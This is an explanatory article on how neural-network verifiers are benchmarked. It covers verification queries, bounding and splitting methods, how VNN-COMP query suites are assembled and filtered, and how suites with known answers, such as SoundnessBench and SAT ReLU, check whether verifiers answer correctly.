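# Benchmarking Neural-Network Verifiers: Query Suites, Perturbation Sizes and Inconclusive Results

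## What does a neural-network verifier decide?

A neural-network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a neural network behaves as specified on every input in a given set, or to find an input in that set on which it does not. Researchers build verifiers because a trained network can change its answer when its input changes very slightly, which is hardly acceptable in some of the proposed uses, such as aircraft collision avoidance. Thirteen verifiers appear in the 2026 results of VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition. Benchmarking verifiers means running them on the same problems and comparing their answers and running times.

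### Queries and robustness

A query consists of a network, a set of allowed inputs, a property that the outputs should have, and a time limit. The network is a function f from vectors to vectors, and the verifier tries to decide whether f(x) has the property for every allowed input x. In *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, Albarghouthi (2021) calls the condition on the inputs the precondition and the condition on the outputs the postcondition. A counterexample is an input that meets the precondition but whose output breaks the postcondition.

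ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is a common source of queries. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) verified properties of 45 small networks from an early prototype of the system. Each network scores five possible advisories, and the system selects the advisory with the lowest score. One property requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed threshold whenever an intruder is at least 55,947 feet away and much slower than the system's own aircraft.

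Most work on verification concerns a more generic property, local robustness. A network that assigns class y to an input c, such as a photograph, is locally robust at c if it also assigns y to every x within distance ε of c. The perturbation radius ε is meaningful only together with a norm (the way of measuring distance) and an input scale. In the ℓ∞ or maximum norm, the distance between two images is the largest change in any single pixel; in the ℓ2 norm, it is the straight-line distance. In Albarghouthi's example, brightness runs from 0 to 1 and one black pixel turns white, which puts the altered image at distance 1 from the original in both norms. But the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1 also contains the all-black and all-white images, and nobody would want the classification to stay the same for those. The ℓ2 ball of radius 1 allows only a few pixels to change substantially.

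The margin m(x) is the score of class y minus the highest score of any other class. The network is robust at c exactly when m(x) is above 0 for every x in the ball.

A network small enough to work out by hand shows most of what matters here. It has one input x, two hidden units, and the margin as its output:

m(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is the function max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. At most one of the two hidden units is therefore positive for any given x. Their sum is |x|, so m(x) = 1 − |x|. Suppose the property is that m(x) is positive for every x within ε of 0. It holds for every ε below 1 and fails once ε reaches 1, because m(1) = 0.

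The value 1 is this network's critical radius at the input 0, the radius at which robustness stops holding. A larger ball contains every smaller one, so robustness at one radius implies robustness at all smaller radii. A verifier can therefore narrow the range containing the critical radius by repeatedly halving it. Katz and colleagues used this method on an ACAS Xu network and found that the critical radius at one of their five test inputs lies between 0.025 and 0.05 in the ℓ∞ norm.

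### Why sampling is not enough

Testing means running the network on a finite list of inputs. If ε is 1.001 in the example, the property is false, but the inputs that violate it lie in two slivers at the ends of the allowed interval, about 0.1% of its length in total. A hundred inputs drawn uniformly at random miss both slivers about 90% of the time. At ε = 0.999 the property is true, but no number of passed tests can prove it, because infinitely many inputs remain untested. Katz and colleagues made the same criticism of testing for ACAS Xu, arguing that the 1.5 million simulated encounters in its earlier certification work could not rule out faulty behaviour somewhere in a continuous input space.

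### Sat, unsat, sound, complete

Verifiers take their vocabulary from satisfiability solvers, programs that look for values that make a formula true. In verification, the formula describes a counterexample. For the small network, the formula is −ε ≤ x ≤ ε and m(x) ≤ 0. "Sat" means that such an x exists, so the property is violated. "Unsat" means that none exists, so the property holds. Newcomers often expect the reverse. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), which formally defines the language in which the field writes its queries, defines a query as satisfiable if some input makes all its assertions true, and unsatisfiable otherwise. A solver must return either "unsat" or a satisfying input. Anyone can check a sat answer by running the network on the input supplied, but a bare "unsat" can't be checked this way.

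A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. Even careful sampling cannot meet this standard. SobolBox, an entrant in VNN-COMP 2026, samples the network, refines the most promising points by optimisation, and returns unsat if the range of outputs it has seen excludes a violation. The network's true output range may be wider and include a violation, so the tool's description in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, labels its unsat answers unsound.

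A verifier is complete if it would decide every query in its class, given enough time and memory. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) requires that a complete solver never return "unknown" and that every violation it reports be real. A complete verifier can still reach a time limit before it finds an answer. This is one kind of inconclusive result, a term for any outcome that is neither a proof nor a counterexample.

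A program may not be sound and complete even if the algorithm it implements is. Katz and colleagues proved that their procedure, Reluplex, is sound and complete, but they implemented it in floating-point arithmetic for speed. They added checks on the rounding error and acknowledged that these do not guarantee soundness.

### Bounding

How can a program cover infinitely many inputs at once? The cheapest way is to push a whole interval through the network, a technique known as bound propagation. In the example x ranges over [−ε, ε]. So ReLU(x) lies in [0, ε], and so does ReLU(−x). Subtracting the worst case of each from 1 gives

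m(x) ≥ 1 − 2ε

This bound is sound, and it proves the property whenever ε is below 0.5. From 0.5 up to 1, the property is still true, but the bound is 0 or less, which neither proves nor disproves it. From 1 on, the property is false and the bound is still 0 or less, so a failed bound is not evidence of a violation.

ReLU(x) reaches ε only at x = ε, and ReLU(−x) reaches ε only at x = −ε, so no single input does both. The slack arises because interval arithmetic keeps a separate range for each unit and drops the relation between them. Albarghouthi calls the interval method non-relational for this reason.

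Linear bounds keep some of the relation between ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). On [−ε, ε], the graph of ReLU(x) lies on or below the line (x + ε)/2, and that of ReLU(−x) lies on or below (ε − x)/2. The two lines sum to ε, so m(x) ≥ 1 − ε, which is exact. CROWN, a widely used method, carries such linear bounds through all the layers of a network. The gap between 0.5 and 1 therefore comes from using intervals, and linear bounds close it here. They may not do so in larger networks. Linear bounds are sound too, but *Closing the Loop* (2026) notes that they may be too loose to certify a property on their own.

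### Splitting

The general remedy is to split the problem into pieces and bound each one. In the example, we can split at x = 0. For x from 0 to ε, ReLU(−x) is 0 and ReLU(x) is at most ε, so plain intervals give m(x) ≥ 1 − ε. By symmetry, the same bound holds from −ε to 0. The bound is positive for every ε below 1, which closes the gap.

Branch-and-bound turns this into an algorithm. The verifier computes a bound for the whole query and stops if the bound proves the property. Otherwise, it splits the query into two subproblems and repeats the procedure on each, until every subproblem has a proof or one of them yields a counterexample. It can split the input set, as above, or split on a hidden unit. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) describes the second kind of split, in which the verifier chooses an unstable unit, one whose input z can take either sign over the allowed set, and treats z ≥ 0 and z < 0 as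 separate cases. In each case the ReLU is a straight line. The method is complete because once every unit has a fixed sign, the whole network is a single affine function (a weighted sum plus a constant), and the remaining check is easy, as *Learning to Split* (2025) points out.

For images, splitting on units is usually the better choice. A small colour image has 3,072 input values, and halving the range of each once would produce 2^3072 boxes. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) reports that splitting on ReLU units is far more efficient than splitting such high-dimensional inputs. But a split can fail to improve the bound if the verifier doesn't apply the split condition to the other units. Suppose a verifier handles the case x ≥ 0 in the example by marking the first unit as active, but still lets x range over all of [−ε, ε] when it bounds the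 second. It then gets 1 − 2ε again. Beta-CROWN introduced a way to include the split condition in the bounds with little extra computation.

### Searching for counterexamples

Bounding methods approach the smallest margin from below, while a falsifier approaches it from above by searching for an input with as low a margin as possible. The standard search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at a point in the allowed set and repeatedly steps in the direction that lowers the margin fastest, returning to the nearest allowed input whenever a step leaves the set. In the example, PGD started anywhere to the right of 0 moves right until it stops at x = ε, where the margin is 1 − ε. Started at exactly 0, it stays there because the slopes of the two units cancel, which is one reason to start from random points. If PGD reaches a margin of 0 or less, it has found a counterexample and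 the query is sat. Otherwise, the query could still be either sat or unsat.

| Radius ε | Interval bound | Bound after splitting at 0 | Lowest margin PGD reaches | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | unsat |
| 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | unsat |
| 1.2 | −1.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 | sat |

The VNN-COMP 2026 results give a rough idea of how many queries a verifier can settle without splitting. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entrant, runs PGD and then linear bound propagation, then stops. Ladner and colleagues credit it with 1,007 sat answers (counterexamples) and 544 unsat answers (proofs). The winner, α,β-CROWN, which adds branch-and-bound, had 1,182 and 1,982. SuperSimple therefore found 85% as many counterexamples but only 27% as many proofs. However, SuperSimple has results on 17 suites of queries and α,β-CROWN on 24, so some of the missing proofs may belong to the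 other seven. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if splitting matters mainly for queries whose property is true.

### Why the cost can explode

In the worst case, each unstable unit doubles the number of cases, so n of them give 2^n combinations of signs. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 ReLU units each, and 2^300 is about 2 × 10^90. In practice, verifiers usually need to check far fewer cases. In the small network, one cut at x = 0 settles both units. In larger networks, Katz and colleagues often saw that after splits on about 10% of the units, the tightened bounds fixed all the others. The order of splitting also matters. *Learning to Split* works through a toy network in which one choice of first unit settles a whole branch immediately, while the other requires further splits.

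Verification can still take a lot of computation. Reluplex took about 1.5 million splits and 110 hours in total to prove the clear-of-conflict property described earlier for 41 networks, and it timed out on the other four. Katz and colleagues also gave eight simple queries to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver, with a limit of four hours each. Gurobi finished three of them in about a second apiece and timed out on five. Its logs showed that the three it finished were the ones where it could avoid case-splitting.

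No verifier for ReLU networks can be fast on every query unless P = NP. Katz and colleagues proved that the verification problem for these networks is NP-complete by building logical formulas out of ReLUs. For example, if q₁, q₂ and q₃ are each 0 or 1, then 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) computes the logical "or", which equals 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. A verifier that was fast on every query could therefore be used to solve every problem in NP quickly.

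### What a benchmark is meant to measure

If no complete verifier can be fast on every query, the tools have to be compared by experiment on queries that people care about. Ladner and colleagues state the aim of VNN-COMP as an objective comparison of methods "in terms of scalability and speed". In practice that means counting the queries each tool decides within the time limit and recording how long it takes. Neither figure is worth much without a measure of how reliable the answers are. A program that immediately prints "unsat" would decide every query about the network 1 − |x| faster than any real verifier, and it would be right at every radius below 1.

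## How is a suite of verification queries put together?

The score of the program that always prints "unsat" depends on which queries it gets. Putting together a suite of queries means choosing an application, networks, inputs, properties, a random seed, a time limit, and perhaps a filter. In VNN-COMP, the person who proposes a suite makes nearly all of these choices. The competition calls a query an "instance" and a suite a "benchmark".

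Many people who propose suites also write verifiers. Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, report that each team could propose one suite in 2021. From 2022 a team could submit or endorse up to two, so that a company could propose a suite without entering a tool. Collins Aerospace, for example, has contributed networks that estimate how long an aircraft component will last. Still, going by the names Ladner and colleagues list, 13 of the 24 suites in the main 2026 ranking came from people who also entered a verifier that year, including seven that the α,β-CROWN team proposed or co-proposed.

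Since 2024 the teams have also voted on the suites. A suite enters the "regular" track if at least half of the participants vote to score it, and the "extended" track if it gets fewer votes but at least one (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*). The regular track had 12 suites that year. It had 16 in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026 the regular track had 24 suites with 3,373 queries, and the extended track had six suites with 245 queries.

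Voting helps keep out suites that only the proposer's tool can handle. But teams have little reason to vote for a suite their own tool can't load, so voting probably also favours the kinds of network that many tools already support. Only six of the 13 tools have a score in the 2026 extended track.

### From an application to a pair of files

The 2026 applications include collision avoidance, power grids, database indexing, malware classification, chatbot safety and a good deal of image classification. Proposers must convert each into files that every verifier can read. Since 2021, VNN-COMP has used the ONNX format for networks and VNN-LIB for properties. In VNN-LIB 1.0, the counterexample formula for the small network 1 − |x| at radius 0.8 becomes the three assertions X0 ≥ −0.8, X0 ≤ 0.8 and Y0 ≤ 0, where X0 is the input and Y0 is the output.

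VNN-LIB 1.0 assumes a single network with one input tensor and one output tensor (a tensor is an array of numbers). When a property needed more than this, proposers built the rest of it into the network. The LinearizeNN suite tests whether an aircraft-taxiing controller stays close to a linear function of its own input. Its proposers added a connection that copies the input to the output, and then a linear layer that does the comparison. The power-grid suite, ml4acopf, needs sines and cosines, which VNN-LIB 1.0 lacks, so its networks include the calculation of how much the physical constraints are violated.

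Roy and colleagues object to such workarounds because the tools then verify a different file from the one people deploy. They also point out that version 1.0 has no formal syntax, which led tool developers to implement incompatible variants. A tool could therefore fail on a query for reasons unrelated to verification.

VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and lets a query refer to several networks, several uses of one network, and hidden layers. Checking monotonicity, for instance, requires comparing two runs of the same network on different inputs, and under version 1.0 a proposer had to merge two copies of the network into one model to do this. All 24 regular suites in 2026 came in both versions, while four of the six extended suites existed only in version 2.0.

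Proposers also change the networks so that the tools can handle them. The vision-transformer suite uses models with two or three layers, and its proposers replaced layer normalisation, a standard component of transformers, with batch normalisation, which is easier to verify. The YOLO object-detection suite replaces the main part of YOLOv2 with a much smaller network. These changes are sensible if nobody could solve the suite otherwise, but they mean that a good score on the transformer suite is evidence about very shallow transformers.

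The way the proposer trains the networks also affects the results. The CORA team's suite uses one architecture on three image datasets with three training methods, two of which aim to make the network easier to verify. Using only those two methods would make every tool look stronger.

### Inputs, properties and the seed

To build local robustness queries, proposers usually draw images at random from a test set and assign a perturbation radius to each. They normally discard images that the network already misclassifies, as König (2025) notes of the 2022 image suites in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*. Such an image is its own counterexample at any radius, so every tool could easily answer sat.

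Queries for other applications are built differently. The safeNLP suite starts from sentences, such as a user asking whether they are talking to a robot. Its proposers generated variants of each sentence that keep its meaning, turned them into vectors of 30 numbers, and took the smallest box that contains them all. The property holds if the network assigns every point in the box to the same class as the original sentence. The ACAS Xu properties come from Katz and colleagues' original study. Four apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each, which gives 4 × 45 + 6 = 186 queries.

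Random choices can tilt a suite without anyone intending it. The TLL suite contains networks with a special lattice structure, two inputs and one output. Each property compares the output with a random threshold, in a random direction. The proposer, James Ferlez, sampled outputs so that the threshold would be about equally likely to fall inside or outside the network's output range. If it falls inside, some outputs lie above it and some below, so the property is false whichever direction it has. If it falls outside, one direction is true and the other false. The share of sat queries should therefore be about

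½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾

Ferlez acknowledges that the scheme favours queries that have counterexamples. A tool with a good falsifier and weak bounds will look better on this suite than on one with an even mix.

In 2021 the VNN-COMP organisers encouraged proposers to supply a script that generates fresh queries from a new random seed for the final evaluation, and in 2022 they made this mandatory. The purpose is to stop teams from tuning their tools to individual queries. Teams can still tune to a suite as a whole, since the networks usually stay the same, and the rules allowed this. A new seed doesn't change the ACAS Xu suite, which always consists of the same 186 queries.

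### Filtering

Brix and colleagues advise proposers to avoid tasks so hard that no participant solves any, or "so easy that every tool can solve all of them". Randomly drawn images often produce tasks that are too hard or too easy, so proposers filter the images.

The vision-transformer suite has the strictest filter. It uses CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, with a perturbation radius of 1/255. The α,β-CROWN team removed every image for which PGD with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts found a counterexample, and every image that a plain CROWN-like bound could easily verify. It then randomly selected 100 of the remaining images for each of two models.

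For the CIFAR-100 suite (the same kind of photographs, in 100 classes), the team again removed the queries that plain CROWN proves, but kept some with counterexamples to catch unsound tools. These make up about 18% of the total, or roughly 36 of 200 queries. The always-"unsat" program would get all of them wrong, whereas on the transformer suite it would fail only where PGD missed a counterexample. The transformer suite's proposers warn that, for this reason, it may not reveal soundness problems.

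An invented example shows how such filters change scores. Suppose PGD breaks 200 of 1,000 images and CROWN proves another 600, which leaves 200 unsettled. Tool A runs only PGD and CROWN. Tool B adds branch-and-bound, which settles half of the remaining 200. Tool C uses PGD with a different bounding method, which proves only 400 of the 600 that CROWN proves, but also 60 that CROWN can't.

| Tool | Solved out of all 1,000 | Solved out of the 200 left after filtering |
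|---|---|---|
| A: PGD and CROWN | 800 (80%) | 0 (0%) |
| B: A plus branch-and-bound | 900 (90%) | 100 (50%) |
| C: PGD and other bounds | 660 (66%) | 60 (30%) |

B's lead over A grows from 10 percentage points to 50. C moves from last place to second because the filter removed the 200 images on which C was weaker than CROWN and kept the 60 on which it was stronger. All these figures are correct, but only the first column estimates how many images a user could expect to verify.

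The table suggests that filtering queries with its own method can both help and hurt a team. CROWN is the starting point of α,β-CROWN, so the filter removes that tool's easiest proofs and puts plain CROWN at a disadvantage against any rival with different bounds. But the remaining queries are left to the later stages of α,β-CROWN, which its developers designed for cases where plain CROWN fails. Whether the team gains overall depends on how good those stages are compared with other teams' methods, and results on the filtered suite can't separate the quality of those stages from the effect of the selection.

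The 2026 suite Challenging Certified Training uses a complete verifier to filter candidate queries. Its proposer, Konstantin Kaulen, ran α,β-CROWN in its standard configuration on 10,000 test images for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds. For each network he then drew two queries that took up to 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds and three that timed out. Timeouts made up 5% of the 60,000 original queries but make up 30% of the suite (18 of 60).

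This selection gives a good spread of difficulty as measured by α,β-CROWN. Queries that are easy for α,β-CROWN but hard for other tools are rare in the suite, while all the queries on which α,β-CROWN timed out are eligible for the largest groups. If another tool does well on the suite, that shows it can solve some queries that α,β-CROWN couldn't, but not that it is better across all the networks' test images.

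Proposers can also filter queries by adjusting the property. In the power-grid suite, they varied the perturbation size and the tolerated violation until a simple PGD search no longer found counterexamples easily. As with the transformers, this removes the sat answers that are easiest for a tool to find.

### Six hours per suite

The proposer also sets a time limit for each query. VNN-COMP's rules allow these limits to total at most six hours per suite, so a suite with more queries has less time for each.

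| Suite | Queries | Seconds per query | Total seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | 1,080 | 20 | 21,600 |
| Vision transformers | 2 × 100 = 200 | 100 | 20,000 |
| ACAS Xu | 4 × 45 + 6 = 186 | 116 | 21,576 |
| Traffic signs | 3 × 3 × 5 = 45 | 480 | 21,600 |
| VGG-16 | 18 | 1,200 (average) | 21,600 |

The 116-second limit for each ACAS Xu query comes from dividing six hours by 186 queries. The original running times ranged from seconds to days. On the clear-of-conflict property, Reluplex averaged about 2.7 hours for each network on which it finished.

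A short limit leaves little time for branch-and-bound, so it favours tools that compute good bounds quickly. A long limit rewards search, but the suite then has few queries, so each one affects the score more. How short a limit is also depends on the network. Twenty seconds go much further on the safeNLP networks, which have 128 hidden units, than on VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The CORA team chose a short limit to encourage fast verification.

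In the TLL suite, the six-hour limit determines which networks are included. Ferlez generated 240 networks, 30 in each of eight sizes, and a script selects as many as fit within the limit. In 2026, it selected 32.

The organisers do not seem to have enforced the cap strictly. Ladner and colleagues report limits that add up to 15 hours for LinearizeNN and 11.5 hours for ml4acopf, or 900 and 600 seconds per query. Under the cap, the limits would have been 360 and about 313 seconds per query, and some of the slower answers might have become timeouts.

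### Forty-five queries, nine images

A suite can contain much less evidence than its number of queries suggests. The traffic-sign suite has three networks, three images for each network and five radii for each image (1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 on the pixel scale). A network that is robust at one radius is also robust at all smaller radii, so as the radius grows, the correct answers for an image can switch at most once, from unsat to sat. This allows six possible patterns of answers, compared with 2⁵ = 32 for five unrelated queries. The suite's correct answers therefore show roughly where the critical radius lies for nine images.

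Queries can also depend on one another without such a logical link, because they share a network. The YOLO suite has 72 queries on one network, and LSNC-ReLU, which concerns the stability of a controller, has 80 on one network. A tool that doesn't support an operation in the network can't solve any of the suite's queries, while a tool whose bounds happen to be tight for that network may solve nearly all of them.

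Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this problem. If n queries come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a group, the queries carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For the traffic signs, n is 45 and m is 5. With ρ = 1 the formula gives nine, the number of images, and with ρ = 0.5 it gives 15. For LSNC-ReLU all 80 queries form one group, so even a correlation of 0.1 brings them down to about nine. Nobody has published values of ρ for these suites as far as the competition reports show, so the figures only illustrate the size of the effect. In any case, more queries on the same network make the estimate for that network more precise but say little about how a tool would do on the next one.

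ACAS Xu is better in this respect, with 45 networks, but they all have the same architecture and come from the same system. Of its 186 queries, 180 check the same four properties.

### Familiar data and tuned tools

König observes that work on local robustness most often uses classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, as benchmarks. He adds that researchers typically evaluate a new method on a few suites, often created solely for that purpose. VNN-COMP has become more varied than this. In 2022, half of its 12 suites concerned the robustness of image classifiers, including 13 CIFAR networks. In 2026, at least six of the 24 regular suites still used MNIST or CIFAR images for some or all of their queries.

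Developers can tune their tools to a suite they already know. According to Brix and colleagues' review of the first three years, many of the most successful tools are portfolios of strategies with many settings, which can change performance a lot. Teams could choose these settings separately for each suite, and in practice for each network. Brix and colleagues therefore conclude that running old tools on new suites, or new tools on old ones, would not give a meaningful measure of progress. They suggest generating random networks as well as random properties, which would force developers to automate the tuning.

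König took the position of a user who runs the tools as they come. He collected 79 networks from the verification literature, 41 trained on MNIST and 38 on CIFAR-10, drew 100 images for each, and ran eight complete verifiers with their default settings and a limit of one hour per query. His main analysis uses a radius of 0.012. On the ReLU networks without max-pooling (2,500 queries per dataset), the three verifiers that use graphics processors gave these results:

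| Verifier | MNIST queries solved | CIFAR-10 queries solved |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,247 | 1,828 |
| MN-BaB | 2,103 | 1,639 |
| BaDNB | 1,188 | 2,332 |

BaDNB comes last by a wide margin on MNIST and first on CIFAR-10. König concludes that the leading verifiers complement one another and that none dominates, though a competition ranking gives a different impression.

His counts of sat and unsat answers suggest a more specific explanation. Of the 2,308 MNIST queries that at least one of the three tools solved, 2,180 were unsat, while 2,262 of the 2,364 solved CIFAR-10 queries were sat. The MNIST half therefore mostly tests how well a tool proves robustness, and the CIFAR-10 half how well it finds counterexamples. BaDNB's lead on CIFAR-10 must come largely from counterexamples, as only 102 solved queries there were unsat. Someone who reported only the MNIST results would have reached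 the opposite conclusion about which tool is better from someone who reported only the CIFAR-10 results. Default settings may also have hurt some tools more than others, so these results don't contradict VNN-COMP's, which come from tuned tools on other networks.

### Generating queries systematically

In *Systematic Generation of Diverse Benchmarks for DNN Verification*, Xu, Shriver and colleagues (2020) propose leaving fewer of these choices to developers. They are concerned about selection bias, since the queries a developer picks may not represent any broad or important class of problems. They want a suite to be diverse in structure and difficulty, to reflect real uses, and to change as verifiers improve.

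The generator GDVB starts from one seed query and varies the factors that affect how verifiers perform. The network factors include the number of layers, the number of neurons, the layer types and the input dimension. The factors for a robustness property are its radius and the position of its centre.

Trying every combination would be far too expensive. Nine factors with three values each already give 3⁹ = 19,683 queries. GDVB instead computes a covering array, a list of combinations in which every pair of values for every two factors occurs at least once. Take three factors with two values each: a network is shallow or deep and narrow or wide, and the radius is small or large. There are eight combinations, but four are enough:

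- shallow, narrow, small radius
- shallow, wide, large radius
- deep, narrow, large radius
- deep, wide, small radius

The list includes all four pairs of values for any two factors. It may still omit some combinations of three values, such as a deep and wide network with a large radius, so the queries can miss an effect that needs all three.

For each row, GDVB builds a network of the required shape and trains it to imitate the seed network, a technique called distillation. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) used GDVB to produce 90 MNIST queries for testing a new verifier, because the test required problems that force a tool to search through many combinations of active and inactive units. A generator limits a developer's freedom, but the developer still picks the seed, the factors and the range of values.

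Distillation also produces a network that only approximates the old one, so the answer to the seed query may not carry over. In *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*, Li and Nguyen (2025) criticise retraining methods for this and for the computation they require. They argue that many existing suites have become too easy, while the harder ones often remain unsolvable. Their tool, ReluSplitter, makes an existing query harder without changing what the network computes.

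It relies on the fact that ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u) = u for every number u. In Li and Nguyen's example, the inputs satisfy 1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 4 and 1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 2, and one hidden unit computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 1). Its argument lies between 3 and 7, so the unit is always active and a verifier never has to split on it. ReluSplitter picks a number inside that range, here 4.5, and replaces the unit with three:

a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 3.5)

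b = ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ + 3.5)

output = ReLU(a − b + 4.5)

Since a − b equals x₁ + x₂ − 3.5, the output is the same as before. But the argument of a now ranges from −1.5 to 2.5 and that of b from −2.5 to 1.5, so both units are unstable. The example network now has four unstable units instead of two, and 2⁴ = 16 combinations of signs instead of 2² = 4.

Li and Nguyen measured an average slowdown of more than five times on a suite of fully connected MNIST networks. On two suites of convolutional and residual networks, some queries that had taken less than 120 seconds were still unsolved after 1,200 seconds. VNN-COMP 2026 included a ReluSplitter suite in which the generated queries have three times the time limit of their seeds.

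The added difficulty comes from redundant units. The arguments of a and b are always opposites, so fixing the sign of one fixes the other, and only 8 of the 16 combinations can occur. A verifier that detected such pairs could undo much of the transformation. The suite may therefore partly measure how well a tool handles redundant units. This is useful to know, but it differs from how well the tool handles networks that are hard for natural reasons.

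Generating networks from seed networks adds little independent evidence. The 2026 suite has 120 queries and 104 networks but only 20 distinct specifications, and each generated network computes the same function as its seed. The seeds come from ACAS Xu, MNIST and CIFAR-10.

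## How can anyone tell whether a verifier's answer is right?

A query generated by ReluSplitter has the same correct answer as its seed, but for many seeds the only evidence about that answer comes from verifiers. More generally, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) say in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* that most verification suites have no ground truth, meaning a correct answer known independently of the tools under test.

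To check a sat answer, the VNN-COMP organisers run the submitted input through ONNX Runtime (a standard program for executing ONNX files) and test whether the result violates the property. They ignore the output values the tool reports. They have no comparable check for an unsat answer.

### How VNN-COMP settles disagreements

When tools disagree, the rules require the tool that answered sat to provide a valid counterexample. If it does, every unsat answer to that query is wrong and loses 150 points, whereas a right answer earns 10. If the counterexample is invalid or missing, the rules count the sat answer as wrong. Under the 2025 and 2026 rules, one valid counterexample outweighs any number of unsat answers, although Troxell and colleagues describe the procedure as majority voting.

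If nobody submits a valid counterexample, all the unsat answers count as correct. Suppose a tool with a bug answers unsat for the network 1 − |x| at radius 1.001, where the property is false, and every other tool times out. The buggy tool gets 10 points. Wrong unsat answers are most likely to earn points on hard queries, where falsifiers fail and few other tools finish.

Agreement between tools is also weaker evidence when they share code. SuperSimple computes its bounds with auto_LiRPA, a library from the α,β-CROWN team, so a bug in that library could lead both SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN to wrongly report unsat.

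For 2026, Ladner and colleagues list 955 wrong results for Agate, 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and 28 for five other tools combined. These totals include both false proofs and invalid or missing counterexamples. Agate's developer reports a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples, so many of Agate's sat answers may have been right.

The other five tools have no wrong results on record. One of them, Vibecheck, finished second, and its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. Its clean record means no entrant submitted a valid counterexample to any of its 1,947 unsat answers. That is decent evidence that the answers are right, since a dozen other tools worked on many of the same queries, but nobody has checked the proofs.

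### SoundnessBench: planting a counterexample

One remedy is to include queries whose answers the proposer already knows. *SoundnessBench* (2024) describes a way to make sat queries that look unsat. The designers choose a counterexample, an allowed input that the network is supposed to misclassify. They then train the network to misclassify that input and to classify most other inputs correctly and robustly, so that adversarial attacks do not easily find a counterexample.

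These goals pull against each other. If the margin falls gradually towards the planted input, PGD can follow the slope down to it. The low region therefore has to be narrow, as in this hand-made example with one input between −1 and 1:

m(x) = 0.5 − 1000 × [ReLU(x − 0.299) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.3) + ReLU(x − 0.301)]

The bracket is 0 except between 0.299 and 0.301, where it rises to 0.001 and falls again. So the margin is 0.5 almost everywhere and dips to −0.5 at x = 0.3. Outside the dip the slope is zero and PGD doesn't move, so only about one random start in 1,000 finds the counterexample. With two inputs and a dip equally narrow in both directions, it would be about one in a million, and the networks in the VNN-COMP version of the suite have about 12,000 inputs. But a sound verifier can't miss the dip, because any valid lower bound on m over the whole interval is −0.5 or less, so a tool that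 answers unsat here has a bug.

The original suite has 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples. The networks include fully connected, convolutional and vision transformer architectures, with three kinds of activation function. The suite revealed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

The α,β-CROWN team has since proposed a version for VNN-COMP. Its 2025 description stated that every query was sat. A developer who knew this could avoid all penalties by making the tool never answer unsat on the suite, though knowing it wouldn't help the tool find the counterexamples. The 2026 description says only that some of the 60 queries have hidden counterexamples.

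The competition does not seem to use known answers in its scoring yet. Kaulen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the organisers would explore treating them as ground truth, and the 2026 report repeats the sentence. Under a literal reading of the current rules, a verifier earns 10 points for a false unsat on a planted query unless some entrant finds a counterexample.

### SAT ReLU: answers from logic

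Each of the 100 queries in Edoardo Manino's SAT ReLU suite encodes a logical formula with 2 to 100 variables. Fifty of the formulas are satisfiable and fifty are not. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) explains the method for a closely related set of 96 formulas.

To make a satisfiable formula, they pick an assignment of true and false to the variables and generate random clauses that do not contradict it. For an unsatisfiable one, they start from the contradiction "x₁ and not x₁". They then repeatedly replace some clause C by the two clauses "C or xₖ" and "C or not xₖ", which together are equivalent to C. Two such steps can give

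(x₁ or x₂), (x₁ or not x₂), (not x₁ or x₂), (not x₁ or not x₂)

The network has one hidden unit for each clause, which outputs 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false:

ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁), ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The first output, y₁, is 1 minus the sum of these units. For inputs of 0 and 1, it equals 1 exactly when every clause is true. But the query allows all values between 0 and 1, and at x₁ = x₂ = 0.5 all four units are 0 and y₁ is 1, even though the formula is unsatisfiable. The second output, y₂, is used to rule out such inputs. It is the sum of x − ReLU(2x − 1) over the variables, which is 0 if every variable is 0 or 1 and positive otherwise. At x₁ = x₂ = 0.5, y₂ is 1. An input satisfies the query only if y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0, and no such input exists.

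The labels can be trusted only if the construction is correct. Manino and colleagues noticed that the original hardness proof tried to force the inputs to 0 or 1 with a condition that every number between 0 and 1 also satisfies. They replaced it with the condition above.

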